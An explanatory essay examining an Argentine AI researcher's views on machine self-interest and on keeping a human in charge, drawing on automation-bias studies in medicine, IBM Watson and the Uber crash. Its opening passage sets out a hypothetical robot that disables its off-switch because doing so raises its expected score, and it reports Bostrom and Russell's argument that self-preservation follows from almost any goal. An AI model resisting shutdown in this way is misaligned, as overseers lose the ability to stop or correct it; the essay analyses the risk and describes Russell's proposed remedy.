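Suppose completing the task is worth 100 points (V), the chance that someone will switch the robot off first is 0.1 (p), and disabling the switch loses the robot 1 point (c). The robot's expected score is then 90 if it leaves the switch alone and 99 if it disables it. Nothing in the calculation represents fear or a wish to live. Russell proposes leaving the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do something they don't want.

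The phrase "its own interests" in La Nación's paraphrase could therefore refer to what feels good or bad to a conscious machine. It could also refer to a goal that a machine pursues without being conscious, which people can get in the way of. In *¿La inteligencia artificial podría acabar con la humanidad?*, Boyle reports a warning from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that machines with self-preservation as a goal would cause trouble. Bostrom and Russell argue that nobody has to give a machine that goal, because it follows from nearly any other. *La inteligencia artificial y otros riesgos catastróficos o existenciales*, a Spanish book chapter, also allows that a superintelligence could endanger humanity by mistake as well as on purpose.

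Bostrom and Russell show that a machine could be dangerous without being conscious. They do not show that anyone will build a machine that pursues one score so single-mindedly, and the systems people train have messier tendencies than the coffee robot. Still, if capability is enough to make a machine dangerous, the danger could come much sooner than if it required artificial consciousness, in which case it may be as distant as Riccillo thought in 2016. By 2023 more than a thousand technology experts were worried enough to ask companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to OnCuba News' *El día que las máquinas nos superen en inteligencia*. Riccillo has no known statement from after 2016 about that request, superintelligence or human extinction. Neither of her 2026 courses at ITBA lists a unit on these subjects, but both are practical courses,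 where such a unit would be unlikely.

### Does a machine only do what people programmed?

Riccillo also treated machines as tools because, she claimed, their behaviour follows a human program absolutely. This could mean that every step a machine takes is determined by its software, which is as true of a chatbot as of a robot vacuum cleaner. But that does not rule out consciousness in machines, just as the fact that neurons obey the laws of chemistry does not rule it out in people. The claim could also mean that a machine does what its programmers intended. That would be reassuring, but it is often false of systems that learn.

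One of the robots in UNAM's summary learned to walk although nobody had programmed how. This unprogrammed behaviour was welcome because the engineers wanted the robot to walk and could see the result. It was less welcome in the Google image software that Riccillo mentioned in 2016, which mistook a person's arm for part of a dumbbell.

An unintended result is not evidence that a machine has feelings or a will of its own. Treating it as evidence would mean inferring a mind from behaviour, as Lemoine did. But it does count against the idea that people will always control machines because they made them. Riccillo's premise is more useful for assigning responsibility. People chose the examples, set the goal and put the system to use, so they are responsible for what it does, including what they did not foresee.

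## Why she wants a human to have the last word

After Riccillo's talk at the CACIDI congress in 2016, an audience member asked her about the risks of developing AI. She answered, as La Nación quoted her, that people risk thinking something must be true because an AI system has stated it. She called this the real and nearest risk, though she had also spoken that day about a machine that might one day think in terms of its own interests. She concluded that a human being should always have the last word.

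Psychologists call the tendency she described automation bias, and they distinguish two kinds of error that result from it. Both can happen even with simple software, when the person using it stops checking. A doctor makes an error of commission by changing a correct diagnosis because the software suggests a wrong one, and an error of omission by overlooking a fracture because the software didn't flag it.

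### Her reasons

At the congress, Riccillo justified her rule by saying that a person still programs the machine. This is an odd reason to give a person the last word, because if the machine's faults come from people, a human reviewer may add more. It works better as an argument against being in awe of the machine. Fallible people chose the data, the goal and the code, so the output deserves the same scrutiny as a person's work. But this does not show that the human should win every disagreement.

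Her example of a mistake was Google software that treated an arm as part of a dumbbell. The example probably came from an experiment that three Google engineers, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka, published in 2015 as *Inceptionism*. They wanted to see what an image-recognition network had learned, so they started from random noise and altered the picture step by step until the network scored it highly as a dumbbell. The resulting dumbbells had muscular arms attached.

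A person reviewing the network's answers could easily have missed this fault, because the network correctly labels photographs of people lifting dumbbells. The mistake shows up only when somebody tries an unusual case, such as a dumbbell lying on the floor, or investigates what the network has learned. Giving a person the last word on each answer therefore doesn't replace testing the system.

Riccillo recommended such testing in an undated El Cronista article, which first appeared in issue 332 of the business magazine *Apertura*. It discusses the tracking of Covid-19 but not ChatGPT, so it was probably written between 2020 and 2022. She said that a machine learns what people teach it, so its builders should make sure the data represent the problem, ask clients or specialists what the system needs to do, and try it in different situations.

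A system trained on representative data can still make bad choices. In the same article, Adrián Lasso of the software company Baufest discusses a recruitment system that Amazon abandoned because it chose only men. Amazon had trained it on CVs from a ten-year period when most applicants for technical posts were men, and the system rejected a candidate who mentioned captaining a women's chess team. The data described past applicants well enough, but somebody still had to decide which applicants Amazon should want.

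In her 2016 article, Riccillo gave a different kind of reason. She wrote that it would be hard for robots to attain common sense, and that people bring their feelings, experiences and emotions to every decision. She concluded that machines could make suggestions, but people should use their own judgement to decide.

The appeal to common sense has become less convincing. Researchers used to test programs for common sense with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the program had to work out what "it" meant. Programs did poorly on these questions in 2016, but language models now answer most of them correctly. The models still make some mistakes that no sensible adult would make, but a human reviewer can no longer assume that they lack common sense.

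Riccillo's remarks in El Cronista have a similar problem. She said that artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities, did not exist and that there was no sign it ever would. In 2016 she had said only that nobody knew whether artificial consciousness would ever exist. Her claim that there was no sign of artificial general intelligence is hard to defend in late 2026, whatever one thinks current systems lack. She also described AI techniques as simply mathematical tools to help people decide, but a tool can be better than its user at the task. No statement by her on ChatGPT, legal accountability or regulation is known.

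Her appeal to feelings and experience is stronger than it first looks, because many decisions combine a question of fact with a question about what matters. Emotion doesn't make people more accurate, since they also bring tiredness and prejudice to their decisions, and software may be better than a doctor at telling whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. But whether a woman of 88 should have an operation that might give her another year of life but take away her independence depends on what she values. In that case the patient should have the last word, though Riccillo said only "a human being" and didn't specify which one.

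### What doctors do with a machine's advice

Riccillo had proposed at the congress that AI can complement human intelligence, and she repeated the idea in the title of *La Inteligencia Artificial como complemento de la Inteligencia Humana* (2017). Watson, the IBM system she worked on in 2016, was less successful in medicine than the company had hoped. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that, according to internal IBM documents, the cancer version, Watson for Oncology, had made unsafe and incorrect recommendations. Its training relied heavily on hypothetical patients. In one test case, for a patient who was bleeding severely, it suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business to an investment firm. Specialists knew enough to recognise the bad advice, which supports Riccillo's rule.

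Doctors do not always recognise errors in AI recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received recommendations without errors, while the other received deliberate errors in three cases. The first group averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic accuracy and the second 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

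Automation bias may not explain the whole gap. The first group had good advice on all six cases and the second on only three, so doctors in the second group would have had less help even if they had rejected every error. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed doctors overall. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who expects a trained person with the last word to filter out a machine's mistakes.

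Riccillo was right that experience adds something to a decision, but it does not seem to fully protect people from a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly and the most experienced 82 per cent. When it was wrong, the figures fell to about 20 and 46 per cent.

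Relying on AI may also weaken the skill a reviewer needs. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had started using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, doctors could stay in charge for years while becoming less able to notice when the machine was wrong.

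### When the last word adds nothing, or does harm

A reviewer who approves everything satisfies Riccillo's rule in name only. If a clerk has to sign off 300 automated decisions in an eight-hour day, each gets 96 seconds, including the time to open the file, so the employer who set the quota has largely decided how much checking will happen. According to an article in El Cronista on AI in institutional decisions, supervision requires a real capacity to review, understand and correct, not just pressing "accept".

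Reviewers can also adopt an AI system's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations were severely biased towards one group, participants followed them in about 90 per cent of cases, even though they made the final choices themselves.

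The opposite problem arises when the machine is right and the reviewer overrules it. Let a be the share of cases in which the machine is right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The share of correct final decisions is then

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

Review improves on the machine alone only if

(1 − a)c > af.

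A reviewer might correct 60 per cent of a machine's errors but overturn 5 per cent of its right answers. If the machine gets 90 of 100 cases right, this reviewer corrects 6 errors and introduces 4.5 on average, a small gain. If the machine improves to 98, the same reviewer corrects 1.2 and introduces 4.9, so the final result is worse than the machine's own. A reviewer who approves everything corrects no errors and introduces none, so accuracy stays the same.

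Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern when they pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI, as the cancer specialists were better than Watson.

A human veto is riskier when the AI is more capable than the human. Suppose a model and a physicist disagree about a long calculation, and the physicist made the mistake. If the physicist's first verdict were final, the model's correct answer would be recorded as an error.

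Riccillo's rule is still defensible in light of this example, but only if whoever has the last word is obliged to reconsider. Physicists can check a disputed calculation line by line and find the error, but a radiologist can't do that with software that returns only a probability. A sensible version of the rule would let the radiologist overrule the software but require a recorded reason, and the hospital would later count how often these decisions were right. If they were usually wrong, the hospital would have good reason to restrict overruling.

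Some decisions leave no time for human review. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, and a driver may need more than a second to react, so automatic emergency braking would be useless if a person had to approve it each time. People can't have the last word on each of these decisions, but they still have control because they can decide beforehand when the car should brake and whether anyone may sell it, and can investigate its failures afterwards.

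La Nación's report of the congress mentions the Moral Machine, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology survey that consults the public in advance on what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid an accident. The newspaper does not say who brought it up, so the mention is not evidence of Riccillo's opinion. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) reported about 40 million responses. People generally preferred to save more lives rather than fewer, but they also tended to favour people of higher social status. Few engineers would want to build that second preference into a car, so somebody still has to judge the public's answers.

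### Authority, checking and responsibility

Giving a person authority over a machine does not guarantee that they will check what it does. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel and could have braked at any moment, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for not guarding against the complacency that sets in when people monitor an automated system. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

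Vasquez had the final authority and bore the criminal responsibility, yet nobody was checking the car in the seconds before the crash. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they had limited control over. Riccillo's rule could put more people in this position if companies adopted it only as a formality. It would work better if it also required the person with the last word to have the time, information and skill to use it.

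The law doesn't have to place all the responsibility on that person. In *Robótica y Responsabilidad Civil*, Gianfelici (2022) argues for keeping several types of civil liability open for harm caused by robots, rather than tying it to one. A court could then consider a manufacturer's defective product as well as a hospital's careless use of it. Victims would have a remedy even without a special law. The lawyer Marcelo García Sellart told El Cronista that a court would apply existing law and work out how the facts fit it.

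Argentine policy provides context for Riccillo's views. In 2023 the government published the Secretaría de Innovación Pública's *Recomendaciones para una Inteligencia Artificial Fiable*, a manual for public-sector teams that develop or buy AI. It recommends that they decide how humans will control a system before designing it, and later attend to traceability, auditing and monitoring. The manual is not a law, and Congress had passed no general AI law by the end of 2025. In about June 2026, President Javier Milei defended companies run by AI against the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warnings about giving legal personality to corporations that operate without humans. Milei said the legal framework would oblige the machines to follow the rules to avoid bankruptcy, according to Diario Río Negro's *Inteligencia Artificial. Noticias sobre Inteligencia Artificial*. Such a company could face penalties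 after causing harm, but it would have no human inside it to stop a decision beforehand.

### Ethics in every degree

At the congress, Riccillo supported a recommendation that every university degree dealing with AI should also teach its ethics, because people would have to learn not to trust such systems blindly.

Her own recent courses do not show how she would teach it. ITBA's 119-hour *Certificación Avanzada en Data Science* (2026), which she teaches with three colleagues, lists no ethics unit, and neither do the two shorter courses in which she is the only listed teacher. This is weak evidence of inconsistency, because all three are professional certificates, not degrees, and a syllabus does not record everything a teacher says in class.

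The content of an ethics course would matter more than its place on a syllabus. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI, yet its wrong advice still appears to have misled them. Debating what a driverless car should do in an unavoidable crash would probably have helped them even less. Practice with AI errors is more promising. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who had seen a system make errors during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

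Some of that practice could take place in a technical class. The introductory course at ITBA teaches ways to measure a model's performance. Students could use them to find which images a classifier gets wrong and how high its confidence scores are for those images. An ethics teacher could then ask who would be harmed by those errors, and whether anyone would have time to catch them.
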